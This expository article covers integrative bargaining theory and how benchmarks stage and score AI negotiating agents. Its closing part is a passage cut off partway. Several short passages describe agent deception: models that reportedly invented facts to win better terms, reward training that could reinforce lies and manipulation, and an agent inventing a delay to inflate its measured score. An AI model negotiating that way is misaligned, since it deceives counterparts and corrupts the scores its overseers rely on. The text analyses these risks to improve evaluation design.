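# Integrative bargaining and reframing by trained AI negotiating agents

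## Negotiating over interests rather than positions

In a negotiation, parties who need each other's consent, such as a union and an employer, try to agree on terms. In integrative bargaining, they enlarge what there is to share by trading across issues, adding options or coming to see their own interests differently. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Expanding the Pie*, defines it as a strategy of working together to create additional value by uncovering the interests behind each side's demands. The idea came from the study of management and labour disputes about a century ago, and it now also matters to people who build software agents that negotiate on someone's behalf.

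### The library window

The best-known illustration comes from *Constructive Conflict* (1925) by Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management. In a small room of the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting.

"Open" and "shut" were positions, meaning what each party said it wanted. An interest is the need or goal that a position is meant to serve. The other reader wanted more air, and Follett was fine with an open window as long as the north wind didn't blow on her. If they had bargained over positions, they might have left the window half open, with some draught for her and too little air for the other reader. Looking at their interests let them satisfy both in full.

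Follett sorted the ways of dealing with conflict into domination, compromise and integration. Domination is a victory for one side. In a compromise, each side gives up something for the sake of peace. Follett thought such a peace unstable because people who have surrendered part of a desire will later try to get the rest. She pointed to industrial and international disputes in support but offered no systematic evidence. Her complaint that compromise hides what people want is harder to dismiss. During a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in an industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could have expected to get that in one step. The representatives had left room for the employers to cut the figure, so the employers still did not know what the workers really thought they should have.

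Her remedy was to be open and look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward". She added that people sometimes conceal a motive on purpose and sometimes do not know they have it, so a negotiator cannot always discover an interest by asking. If someone is unsure of their own interests, another person's account of those interests can help or mislead them.

Roger Fisher and William Ury turned the distinction into popular advice in *Getting to Yes* (1981), which also retells the window story. They urged negotiators to ask why a party wants what it demands, to invent options before committing to any, and to settle remaining disputes by standards both sides accept. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $90,000 for a machine has stated a position. If the interest behind it is a fear that the machine will break down, a longer warranty may do more than a discount. In *To Mary Parker Follett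 an apology from a fan* (2021), a contributor to the Kluwer Mediation Blog asked the book's editors to credit Follett with much more than the window story, because so much later teaching rests on her work.

### What a deal is worth

A party has reason to sign a deal only if it is better than no deal. Fisher and Ury call a party's best option if talks fail its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose a café buys coffee from a roaster. Another supplier would sell the café the same coffee for $1,000 a month, so $1,000 is the café's reservation value, the worst price it would accept. The roaster could sell the beans elsewhere for $800, which is its own reservation value. The range from $800 to $1,000 is the zone of possible agreement. If the roaster's limit were above the café's, no price would suit both, and each should take its alternative.

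The joint surplus is the parties' total payoff from a deal minus the total payoff from their BATNAs. At a price of $900, the café does $100 better than with the other supplier and the roaster does $100 better than with another customer, so the joint surplus is $200. At $950, the café gains $50 and the roaster gains $150, which still adds up to $200 because the price only changes how they divide the surplus.

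Now let them discuss the time of delivery as well. Delivery before opening time saves the café $150 a month in staff time and costs the roaster $50. With early delivery the joint surplus rises to $300. At a price of $1,000 each side now gains $150, so both prefer this deal to the old one at $900. The old deal fell short of the Pareto frontier, which consists of the deals that no change can improve for one party without a loss to the other. Every deal with early delivery and a price between $850 and $1,150 lies on the frontier. Those deals differ only in who gets how much of the $300. (Interests without a price tag need some other scale, which is a matter for the design of the negotiation.)

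In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie used "distributive bargaining" for negotiation over how to divide a fixed surplus and "integrative bargaining" for negotiation that raises the joint surplus. The café and the roaster bargain integratively when they discover the early delivery and distributively when they set the price, and they may do both in the same sentence.

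### Five routes to an integrative deal

The café and the roaster found their extra $100 by adding an issue. In *Achieving Integrative Agreements* (1983), the social psychologist Dean Pruitt described five ways to reach such agreements. Two research groups that share one microscope and both demand the mornings can illustrate all five.

Expanding the pie means increasing the scarce resource until each party can have what it asked for. For example, if two groups both want a microscope in the mornings, they can borrow a second one. They can do this without knowing why either group wants the mornings, as long as they can find another microscope.

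In nonspecific compensation, one party gets what it wants and gives the other something unrelated in return. For example, if two groups both want the mornings, one could take them and lend the other a technician for a month.

In logrolling, each party gives way on the issue it cares about less, so at least two issues must be in dispute. If the groups are also arguing over who pays for the yearly service, the one with fragile samples might take the mornings and pay the bill, while the one with a tight budget accepts the afternoons and pays nothing.

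In cost cutting, one party again gets what it wants, but the solution reduces or removes the burden this places on the other. For example, the second group may object to afternoons only because its samples are too warm by then. Putting a refrigerator beside the microscope would solve that problem.

In bridging, the parties devise a new option that satisfies the most important interests behind both demands, although neither gets what it originally demanded. Two groups may both want a microscope in the mornings, one because the building vibrates less before the traffic starts and the other because it has to report results by midday. If both load their samples in the evening and the microscope runs unattended overnight, the first group avoids the vibration from traffic and the second has its results by morning.

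Real cases do not always fit one category. Follett's window is closer to cost cutting than to bridging by Pruitt's definitions, though it looks like bridging. She got exactly what she had demanded, a shut window, and the open window next door removed the disadvantage to the other reader. The category matters less than the information each route requires. A negotiator can logroll knowing only which issues the other side cares about more. Pruitt observed that cost cutting and bridging usually require some knowledge of the interests behind the proposals. He arranged interests in trees, with more basic ones underpinning the more superficial. A party might ask for mornings because it wants a still building, and want a still building because it needs sharp images, which a vibration-proof table might also provide. Each step down the tree opens more ways to satisfy the party. A negotiator, human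 or AI, could therefore become very good at trading across a fixed list of issues without ever bridging.

In Pruitt's account, parties are more likely to reach an integrative agreement if they hold to their aspirations, rather than giving way early, while cooperating to find a way to meet them. Contentious behaviour, by which he meant anything designed to extract concessions, can help or hinder depending on how a party uses it. He also thought that integrative agreements usually require a third party who works with both sides on a new option.

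The five routes also occur in real negotiations. *An Analysis of Integrative Outcomes in the Dayton Peace Negotiations* applies them to the eight issues of the 1995 agreement that ended the war in Bosnia. The study found integrative elements even though the talks involved redistributing what had been Yugoslavia. It also found that one agreement can combine several distributive and several integrative outcomes.

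### The negotiator's dilemma

The two readers in the library could speak candidly and safely because neither could profit from learning about the other's dislike of draughts or need for air. In most commercial negotiations, at least one side can profit from what the other reveals. David Lax and James Sebenius made this problem the centre of *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). Their "negotiator's dilemma" is that the disclosure that creates value also helps the other side to claim it.

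In the coffee deal, if both parties disclose their true values and limits, they find the early-delivery option, set the price at $1,000 and gain $150 each. If both conceal them, early delivery never comes up, and they settle at $900 and gain $100 each. If only the café is open, it tells the roaster what early delivery is worth and what the rival supplier charges, while the roaster pretends that early delivery is a great burden and holds out for $1,140. The café then gains $10 and the roaster $290. If only the roaster is open, the café can feign indifference to early delivery and pay $860, which swaps their gains.

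| | Roaster discloses | Roaster conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Café discloses | café $150, roaster $150 | café $10, roaster $290 |
| Café conceals | café $290, roaster $10 | café $100, roaster $100 |

With these invented but unexceptional numbers, the café does better by concealing than by being open, whatever the roaster does. It gets $290 rather than $150 if the roaster is open, and $100 rather than $10 if the roaster conceals. The roaster faces the same choice, so if each party follows its own advantage, both end with $100 when they could have had $150. The lopsided deals, in which only one party is open, each have a joint surplus of $300 and lie on the Pareto frontier. Anyone who judged the negotiation by joint surplus alone would therefore give full marks even to the deal that leaves the café with $10.

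People tend to resolve the dilemma by withholding information. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2000) write in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* that most negotiators expect competition, and that many conclude they should conceal their reservation prices. Their own experiments examined outright lies in ultimatum bargaining, where a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders who learned that a proposer had lied rejected that proposer's offers more often than similar offers from truthful proposers or unexposed liars. Despite these rejections, the exposed liars hardly changed their later behaviour.

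The table overstates the trap in one respect, because it allows only full disclosure or none. A party can reveal which issues matter to it without revealing its reservation value. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), an article for managers, relies on this distinction for much of its advice. Where trust is low, Max Bazerman suggests offering a little information about trades one would be willing to make, since the other side may reciprocate. He also recommends making three quite different offers at once, all equally profitable to the party that makes them. If the other side dislikes all three but objects most to the first and the third, its objections indicate what it cares about, and the party making the offers has revealed little about its own limit. In a third technique, which he takes from the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa, the parties sign a contract and then ask an outsider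 to look for a deal that both prefer. Each may veto the result and keep the original contract, so candour is safer than it was before the signing.

Bazerman also believes that sharing information with trusted customers is often worth the risk that they misuse it. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no figures for it. In the coffee example, whether sharing was worth the risk would depend on how likely the roaster was to be honest.

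### The fixed-pie error

Even where candour is safe, negotiators may fail to look for a better deal because they assume none exists. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, describe the fixed-pie error as the assumption that the other party's interests directly oppose one's own when they do not. The café owner who makes this error never mentions early delivery because she assumes that if it helps the café, it must hurt the roaster just as much.

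The central evidence comes from two studies in which Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie compared what negotiators believed about the other party's interests with how well they bargained. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) reported that most participants began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to theirs. Many learned otherwise while they talked, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who perceived the other side accurately performed better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Some of that advantage may reflect general skill, since a capable negotiator might both notice more and bargain better, but the timing is still informative. In a companion chapter, Thompson and Hastie (1990) analysed participants' comments during the negotiations and concluded that a false belief at the outset need not ruin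 the result if the negotiator disproves it early.

The mistake is starker when both parties want the same thing. Bazerman describes a simulation in which Thompson gave pairs of negotiators eight issues to settle, two of which were fully compatible, meaning that both sides preferred the same outcome. Even so, 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two issues. An employee who wants more training, for instance, may assume that management wants less and propose a compromise, although management would gladly have agreed to the full amount. Pairs that did reach the shared optimum often came away wrongly believing that they had beaten the other side through persuasion.

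Thompson and Hastie found that this incompatibility error was unrelated to the fixed-sum error, so a negotiator who stops making one may still make the other. Test scenarios for human or AI negotiators should therefore include compatible issues as well as tradeable ones.

Suspicion of the other side also distorts how people read an offer. Bazerman recounts a 1990 experiment by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, who asked two groups to judge the same arms-reduction proposal. The experimenters told one group, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and let the other group think it came from the American president Ronald Reagan.

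| Participants' judgement of the proposal | Told it was Gorbachev's | Led to think it was Reagan's |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Favours both sides equally | 28% | 45% |
| Favours the United States | 16% | 27% |

The terms were identical except for their supposed author. Psychologists call this tendency to discount an offer because the other side made it reactive devaluation. Thompson and Loewenstein point out that refusing to concede leads to deadlock, yet the other side discounts any concession a negotiator makes. Even a truly integrative proposal can therefore fail merely because it came from the counterpart.

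Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, argue that people enter multiparty negotiations with weaker fixed-pie perceptions than they bring to two-party ones. The error may therefore be worst in two-party bargaining, which is the simplest kind to stage and score.

### The AI negotiating agent

An AI negotiating agent here is a language model that exchanges messages and offers on behalf of a principal, the person or firm for whom it negotiates. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then tune to follow instructions. The principal gives the agent private instructions, which typically list the issues, the value of each outcome and the BATNA, and may limit what the agent can reveal or accept. The counterpart,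 human or AI, has its own preferences and sees only the messages. At each turn the model receives its instructions and the conversation so far and generates the next message. The talks end when one side accepts an offer or leaves, or when the permitted number of turns runs out. The agent still faces the negotiator's dilemma. An agent acting for the café would have the figure of $150 in its instructions, and in each message it could state that figure, hint at it, withhold it or deny it. If the instructions contain only positions, the agent has no interests to work from unless it can ask its principal questions.

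Reinforcement learning changes the model through trial and error. Developers run the agent through many negotiations, often against copies of itself, which is called self-play. A scoring rule gives each finished negotiation a numerical reward, which might be the principal's payoff, the joint surplus or some mixture. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the kinds of messages that preceded high rewards more likely and those that preceded low rewards less likely. The algorithm uses only the scores. If the reward is the principal's payoff, a question that uncovers the roaster's real costs and a lie about the café's alternatives can both raise it, and training will make both more frequent, though the developers may have wanted only the question.

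It is unclear whether such an agent can learn to expand the options by finding trades, adding issues and helping a counterpart see its own interests more clearly. It is also unclear whether developers can train it to do this without also training it to manipulate, which here means winning agreement by deceiving the counterpart or bypassing its judgement.

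## Setting up a negotiation and measuring the value it creates

To judge whether an agent created value rather than merely reached a deal, an evaluator has to know which deals were possible and what each was worth to both sides. That information is rarely available in real negotiations, so researchers stage negotiations and assign the preferences. The format comes partly from classroom exercises. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces one 2023 benchmark for language models to the "scoreable games" used to teach negotiation, and *PieArena* (2026) stages scenarios like those MBA students practise on.

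### A job offer with two issues

A firm wants to hire a candidate, and they have to agree on a start date and a place of work. The firm has a project about to begin, so it cares mostly about an early start. The candidate cares mostly about working remotely. A halfway date or a hybrid week gives each side half of what it could have won on that issue.

| Issue | Outcome | Points for the firm | Points for the candidate |
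|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Early | 40 | 0 |
| | Halfway | 20 | 5 |
| | Late | 0 | 10 |
| Location | Office | 10 | 0 |
| | Hybrid | 5 | 20 |
| | Remote | 0 | 40 |

Each side sees only its own column. The firm's BATNA is to hire another applicant and the candidate's is to accept another offer, each worth 15 points.

If they split both issues, the firm gets 20 points for the date and 5 for the location, and the candidate gets 5 and 20, so each ends with 25. Their BATNAs are worth 30 points combined, so the joint surplus is 50 − 30 = 20. If they logroll, the firm gets its early start and the candidate works remotely, so each ends with 40. The joint surplus is then 80 − 30 = 50, the most that any of the nine possible contracts can yield.

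A trade can also leave both sides worse off than their BATNAs. With a late start and office work, each side wins the issue it cares about less and ends with 10 points. Two agents could reach this deal if they exchange concessions without finding out what matters to the other.

### From example to test

To run the example as a test, a developer needs the private payoff tables, the BATNAs, a limit on the length of the talks, a contract with fixed fields and a script that calculates each side's payoff from the contract. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) give a complete set-up of this kind in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. They adapted "New Recruit", a teaching case in which a hiring manager and a candidate negotiate seven issues. Each agent's instructions contain its payoff table and a BATNA worth 4,500 points. At every turn, the agent writes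 a message and fills in a structured record, which has a field for each issue and two flags, one to accept the other side's terms and one to take the BATNA. Setting either flag ends the talks.

The final terms are recorded in fields, so the script does not have to interpret any language. It looks up each term in both tables, adds up each side's points and compares each total with that side's BATNA. If the talks fail, each side receives its BATNA.

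The New Recruit tables mix several kinds of issue. Salary is purely distributive. The start date is worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,200 to the candidate, and these values are reversed for vacation, so the two sides can logroll by trading one issue for the other. The training budget is a compatible issue because both sides do best with the largest budget.

The wording of the instructions affects what the test measures. Sehgal and colleagues told both agents never to reveal their points, which is sensible, because two agents that exchange their points tables need only arithmetic to work out a deal. But they also advised the manager to concede on low-value items to win high-value ones, and told the candidate to look for value-creating trades, so an agent that logrolls may only be following this advice.

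The type of limit on a negotiation matters even more. Sehgal and colleagues first gave agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest four to six minutes to negotiate, deducted time for each message at the pace of human speech, and announced the total time only once. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Telling them at each turn how much time remained raised the figure to 32%, although their offers hardly changed. To check whether the model was unable to bargain, the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages, keeping the same model and payoff tables. The agents then reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. Based on an attempt to reproduce an earlier benchmark, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns that results can also depend on the choice of model and the software configuration, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

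### What each measure captures and misses

The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. The split and the logroll in the job offer count equally toward it, although the logroll creates two and a half times as much surplus. Even the contract with a late start and office work counts as a success.

Joint surplus distinguishes these cases. When an evaluator averages it over many negotiations, failed talks have to count as zero. Suppose one agent always closes a deal and always splits, while another logrolls half the time and fails to reach a deal the rest. The first averages 20 points. The second averages 25 across all its negotiations but 50 across those it closed, so leaving out the failures would double its score.

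To compare scenarios with different stakes, evaluators divide the joint surplus by the largest surplus available. The split earns 20 of 50 points of surplus, or 40%. Dividing raw points would give 50 of 80, or 63%, because both figures include the 30 points available without a deal. In New Recruit, adding the two tables shows that the best contract is worth 23,800 points in total. The last offers in the timed negotiations averaged about 19,500, which is 82% of the maximum in raw points but 71% after subtracting the two BATNAs from both figures.

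Neither the joint surplus nor its share of the maximum shows whether a deal is lopsided, and both assume that a point means the same to each side. If every value in the firm's table were multiplied by ten, so that an early start was worth 400 and the BATNA 150, the firm's preferences would be the same, but an early start with a hybrid week would have a higher joint surplus than the logroll (305 against 275).

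The Pareto frontier avoids that assumption. On a chart with the firm's payoff on the horizontal axis and the candidate's on the vertical axis, the frontier starts at the lower right with an early start in the office, worth 50 to the firm and nothing to the candidate. It rises steeply through early and hybrid (45 and 20) to the logroll (40 and 40), then turns left and rises only slightly through halfway and remote (20 and 45) to late and remote (0 and 50). The split, at 25 and 25, lies well inside the frontier. At either end of the frontier, one side gets less than its BATNA, so only the three contracts in the middle are realistic.

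Distance from the frontier measures how much a deal wastes, but straight-line distance can mislead. The frontier contract nearest to the split is early and hybrid (or its mirror image, halfway and remote), about 20.6 points away. The candidate would refuse early and hybrid because it gives them 20 points instead of 25. It is safer to count only improvements that both sides would accept, such as moving from the split to the logroll, which gains each side 15 points. Distance is also zero for every deal on the frontier, including early and hybrid, which has a joint surplus of only 35. By contrast, every frontier deal in the coffee example was worth $300 because the parties could shift money through the price. Without money or something like it, a deal on the frontier can still fall short of the maximum surplus.

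The Nash product multiplies the two sides' gains over their BATNAs. John Nash showed in 1950 that choosing the deal with the highest product is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, including that the choice must not depend on the units either side uses to score deals. The logroll's product is 25 × 25 = 625, and the split's is 10 × 10 = 100. Multiplying all the firm's points by ten multiplies every product by ten, so their order stays the same.

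| Contract | Firm, candidate | Joint surplus | Share of maximum | On the frontier | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, remote | 40, 40 | 50 | 100% | Yes | 625 |
| Early, hybrid | 45, 20 | 35 | 70% | Yes | 150 |
| Halfway, remote | 20, 45 | 35 | 70% | Yes | 150 |
| Halfway, hybrid | 25, 25 | 20 | 40% | No | 100 |

These are the only contracts that beat both BATNAs. A script that computes the Nash product without checking for this can score a deal that harms both sides above no deal. For example, a late start with office work leaves each side 5 points below its BATNA, but the product is −5 × −5 = +25, while no deal scores 0.

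The Nash product also favours even divisions, so a low value may mean either waste or a lopsided split. Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, demonstrated that every measure of joint performance favours particular divisions of the gains in at least some settings. It is therefore wise to report efficiency and division separately. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, did something like this for agents that divided a set of items. Alongside welfare, they measured envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would rather have the other's share. It is also wise to report the effect of delay separately. For bargaining in supply chains, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the share of the best possible surplus both before and after a deduction for each round the agents took.

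### AgenticPay: easy agreement, little value

These measures can differ widely, as a larger test shows. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length. A deal closes if the buyer and seller submit the same contract within 20 rounds.

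The payoffs follow simple formulas. Let V be the most the buyer would pay for the basic product, C the least the seller would accept for it, and p the price. Let b and s stand for what the other terms are worth to the buyer and the seller, with a negative value for a burden. Then

buyer's payoff = V − p + b

seller's payoff = p − C + s

joint surplus = V − C + b + s

The price cancels out of the sum, so only the other terms can raise the joint surplus. In the coffee example, V is $1,000, C is $800, and early delivery makes b $150 and s −$50, so the joint surplus is $300 at any price.

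For each task, the AgenticPay script calculates the largest possible joint surplus and divides each side's payoff by it. It checks that neither side is worse off, then multiplies the two shares together and multiplies the result by four. This gives a quality term that equals 1 only if the parties reach the maximum surplus and split it equally. The main score, out of 100, consists of 20 points for any valid deal and up to 80 for quality, minus about 1% for each round after the first.

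In the café and roaster example, this formula heavily rewards an even split. If they agree on early delivery in the first round and gain $150 each, they score 100. If early delivery never comes up and they gain $100 each, they score about 56. If they agree on early delivery but the roaster takes $290 of the $300, they score about 30. The second deal scores higher than the third even though it loses a third of the available value. That may be a reasonable preference, but it means the score is not a measure of efficiency.

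Liu and colleagues tested three leading commercial models from early 2026 and two open-weight ones, with the same model playing both sides. The models reached agreement easily, with between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations running out of time and the average negotiation ending within seven rounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best main score, at only 42.3 out of 100. Its agreed contracts achieved an average of 67% of the largest possible joint surplus, compared with 57% for the weakest model.

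Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier (within 5% of the maximum) most often, in 21.2% of cases, but many of these deals were lopsided. Liu and colleagues also counted deals that were both near the frontier and reasonably even. For a deal exactly on the frontier, this meant that each side got at least about 28% of the surplus. No model reached such deals in more than 8.9% of its agreements. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the frontier in only 14.5% of cases but made such deals almost as often as Claude (8.1% against 8.5%).

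When Liu and colleagues gave a score of zero to failed talks and to deals that hurt one side, Gemini's average share of the surplus fell from 67% to 54%. Timeouts were too rare to explain the difference, so a fair number of its agreements probably left one side worse off than no deal would have, even though the deal rate would have counted them as successes.

### TERMS-Bench: tracing a failure to the agent

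When a language model negotiates against a copy of itself, a poor result is hard to explain. The buyer may never have asked about the seller's needs, or it may have asked and received a useless answer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) removes this ambiguity by replacing the counterpart with a program whose workings the evaluator knows completely.

In each negotiation over a price, the program has a hidden type, consisting of a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed probabilistic rules decide when it accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. A language model puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. Each of 13 models went through the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal.

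Nearly every model found a deal where one was possible. But among the models that closed at least 97% of the time, the share of the surplus each won for its own side ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, but was at the bottom of that range. GLM-5.1 won more than Claude Opus 4.6 in the deals it closed (0.72 against 0.70), but it closed fewer deals and so scored slightly lower overall. The small model GPT-4o-mini won 0.19, less than a simple rule that conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

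Because the counterpart's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could calculate the best possible strategy against it and examine why an agent fell short. They first gave the agent the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden type. Any improvement meant that the agent had drawn poor conclusions from the conversation. They then told the agent the type, and any further improvement showed how much it had lost to the remaining uncertainty. The rest of the gap came from acting badly on full information. For Claude Opus 4.6, poor conclusions accounted for 18% of the gap, remaining uncertainty for 53%, and acting badly for 29%. For GPT-4o-mini, acting badly accounted for 98%, so better guesses about the counterpart would hardly have helped.

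All 13 models won less from counterparts whose messages honestly reflected their stance than from counterparts whose messages revealed little, though the difference was within the margin of error for four models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle.

The same method could apply to the job offer. A program would play the candidate, and the firm's agent would negotiate once normally and once with the candidate's payoff table in its instructions. If the agent logrolls only in the second run, it has trouble finding out the candidate's priorities. If it splits the difference on both issues even with the table, it has trouble using those priorities to make trades.

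### Errors in scenario design

TERMS-Bench covers only price and leaves negotiations over several issues to future work. In a price-only task, agents create value only by reaching a deal, so the deal rate shows how much value they created. When an agent wins 0.69 of the surplus in a closed deal, the counterpart gets the other 0.31 and no value is lost. A reward based on that share would encourage an agent to claim value.

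Adding issues helps, but most tests offer only a fixed menu of options for each issue. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, the parties choose one of four options on each of five issues, so they can reach only 1,024 possible deals and cannot propose others. Suppose the candidate in the job offer wants to work remotely because of a long commute, and the firm wants office work so that a newcomer learns from colleagues. They might agree on six weeks in the office followed by remote work, or on a desk in a branch near the candidate's home. The contract has no field for either arrangement, so the script would give no credit for it.

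A free-text clause would let the agents write such terms down, but someone would have to decide what they are worth, and the text could hide a harmful condition. Liu and colleagues tested this risk with a scripted buyer who offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition, such as a right to refunds for a century, in text outside the contract's fields. The two models tested as sellers refused, though the trial was small and the clauses were blatant. One way to value new terms is to assign points to the interests they serve, such as hours of commuting saved and weeks spent with colleagues. A human or AI judge would then only have to estimate those quantities for each clause.

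Payoff tables also fix each party's interests in advance. The way a table assigns points can affect the result. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming diminishing returns from better terms, Claude overtook Gemini on the Nash product. A harder problem is that a table cannot change when a party learns something. Suppose the firm's project has slipped by two months and the candidate's agent points this out. A real firm would stop insisting on an early start, but in the test an early start is still worth 40 points, and the firm's agent would lose all of them by giving it up.

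A scenario that allows for reframing needs facts that the agents can uncover by talking, and payoffs that depend on those facts. For example, an early start might be worth 40 points to the firm if the project is on schedule and 5 if it has slipped. One side's private instructions would contain evidence of whether it has slipped. The script should calculate the payoff from whether the project has actually slipped, rather than from what the firm's agent believes at the end. Otherwise the candidate's agent could raise the measured surplus by inventing a delay.

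## What current models achieve without negotiation training

To judge what negotiation training adds, a developer needs to know how a general-purpose model negotiates when given only a role, a payoff table and a counterpart. In one job negotiation over several issues, the strongest models of late 2025 created more value than business students, but they also invented facts to get better terms. Better instructions improve results, but some of the gains disappear when failed negotiations are included.

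### Students and models in the same job case

*PieArena*, by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, makes the most direct comparison with people. It uses five business-school cases, in which the two sides have six rounds to agree.

| Case | What the parties negotiate | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | Six terms of a short consulting job | Students with students, each model with a copy of itself |
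| Top Talent | Seven terms of an executive job | Students with GPT-5, models with other models |
| Z-lab | Two payments for a licence | Models with other models |
| Main Street | The price of a property | Students with GPT-5 |
| Twisted Tree | The price of clearing storm debris | Models with other models |

The first three cases leave room to create value, while the last two concern only price. In SnyderMed, for example, the candidate has debts and so, up to a limit, values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary. The bonus costs the firm only slightly more than salary would, so moving pay from salary to bonus raises the joint surplus.

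In Z-lab, by contrast, the parties can benefit from a disagreement about the future. An inventor licenses a compound to a firm for two payments, one of which is due only if regulators approve the compound. Suppose the inventor thinks approval is 60% likely and the firm thinks it is 20% likely. By their own estimates, a $10 million bonus on approval is worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm only $2 million.

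The comparison of joint surplus is based on SnyderMed. Across 23 pairs of students, the average deal achieved 0.874 of the largest possible surplus. Each of 13 models negotiated against itself 20 times. GPT-5 averaged 0.960, Gemini 3 Pro 0.953 and Grok 4 0.943, all significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800, and the other four did not differ significantly from the students.

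Claude's results hardly varied, which suggests that it kept settling for similar deals. When the researchers matched different models against each other in the cases with several issues, Claude took 58.9% of the surplus on average, the highest share of any model, though its lead in the ranking over Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 was within the margin of error. A developer who chose a model by its share of the surplus would have picked Claude, even though it created less value than the students when it negotiated with a copy of itself.

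Two features of the design probably inflate the models' results. The researchers started with 326 models and removed, among others, those that failed to walk away from an impossible deal or to complete SnyderMed correctly in six trial runs. Unlike the students, a model that negotiates with its own copy also faces a counterpart with the same habits, which may make offers easier to interpret.

### Notes and a plan before each message

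Every model also ran with scaffolding, a set of private steps it completes before each message. The model first updates its notes on the negotiation, which contain both sides' latest offers, the best complete package the counterpart has proposed, and where the counterpart has conceded or resisted. In these notes, it also rates each issue as a high, medium or low priority for the counterpart and marks whether the rating is based on a statement or a guess. It then writes a plan for the round, with a goal, the terms that might move and a package to offer. The model is instructed to trade away issues that matter little to its own side and a lot to the other.

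Agents can use notes on a negotiation to create value or to claim it. In one Top Talent negotiation, a candidate came down from 3.5 weeks of vacation to 2 but kept asking for a salary of about $170,000. The recruiter's notes rated vacation as a low priority for the candidate and salary as a very high one. The recruiter then logrolled, raising its salary offer from $140,000 to $148,000 while keeping vacation at two weeks. In another negotiation, the notes recorded that a recruiter had offered a $40,000 bonus and later cut it to $25,000, and the candidate used the earlier figure to ask for the cut to be reversed.

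In SnyderMed, scaffolding raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903 and Grok 3 from 0.854 to 0.962, but made no detectable difference to GPT-5. *PieArena* attributes this pattern to weaker models struggling to reason about several issues together, which the strongest models can already do. Another, simpler reason is that GPT-5 was already close to the maximum and had little left to gain. Because the plan came with advice to trade across issues, the experiment cannot separate the effect of better notes from that of the advice.

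A larger problem is that these averages leave out failures. They cover only negotiations in which both sides recorded identical terms that satisfied the rules of the case. The table below adds the number of valid deals and the averages recalculated with every failure counted as zero. In each cell, the first figure is without scaffolding and the second is with it.

| Model | Share of maximum, valid deals only | Valid deals out of 20 | Share of maximum, failures as zero |
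|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 → 0.948 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Across all 13 models, scaffolding raised the average score for valid deals from 0.86 to 0.92. When failures are counted as zero, the average went from 0.79 to 0.78, so scaffolding produced no overall gain. Claude clearly benefited, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but far fewer of them. With only 20 attempts per condition, a difference of two or three deals may be chance. Some failures may also be clerical, because a single mismatched field voids an agreement. A developer could fix those errors without improving the bargaining.

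Scaffolding also gives a model more text to handle. In multi-issue cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its own final payoff correctly in 80% of negotiations without scaffolding and 57% with it. Grok 3 did so only about 15% of the time in those cases, yet its valid deals in SnyderMed with scaffolding were among the best. A rough idea of which issues matter more may be enough to find a trade, though not to decide whether a borderline offer beats the BATNA.

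### Students against GPT-5

In Main Street, GPT-5 negotiated the price of a property with students and took 60.3% of the surplus on average. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may come from that role. The result doesn't measure GPT-5's ability to create value because price was the only issue negotiated.

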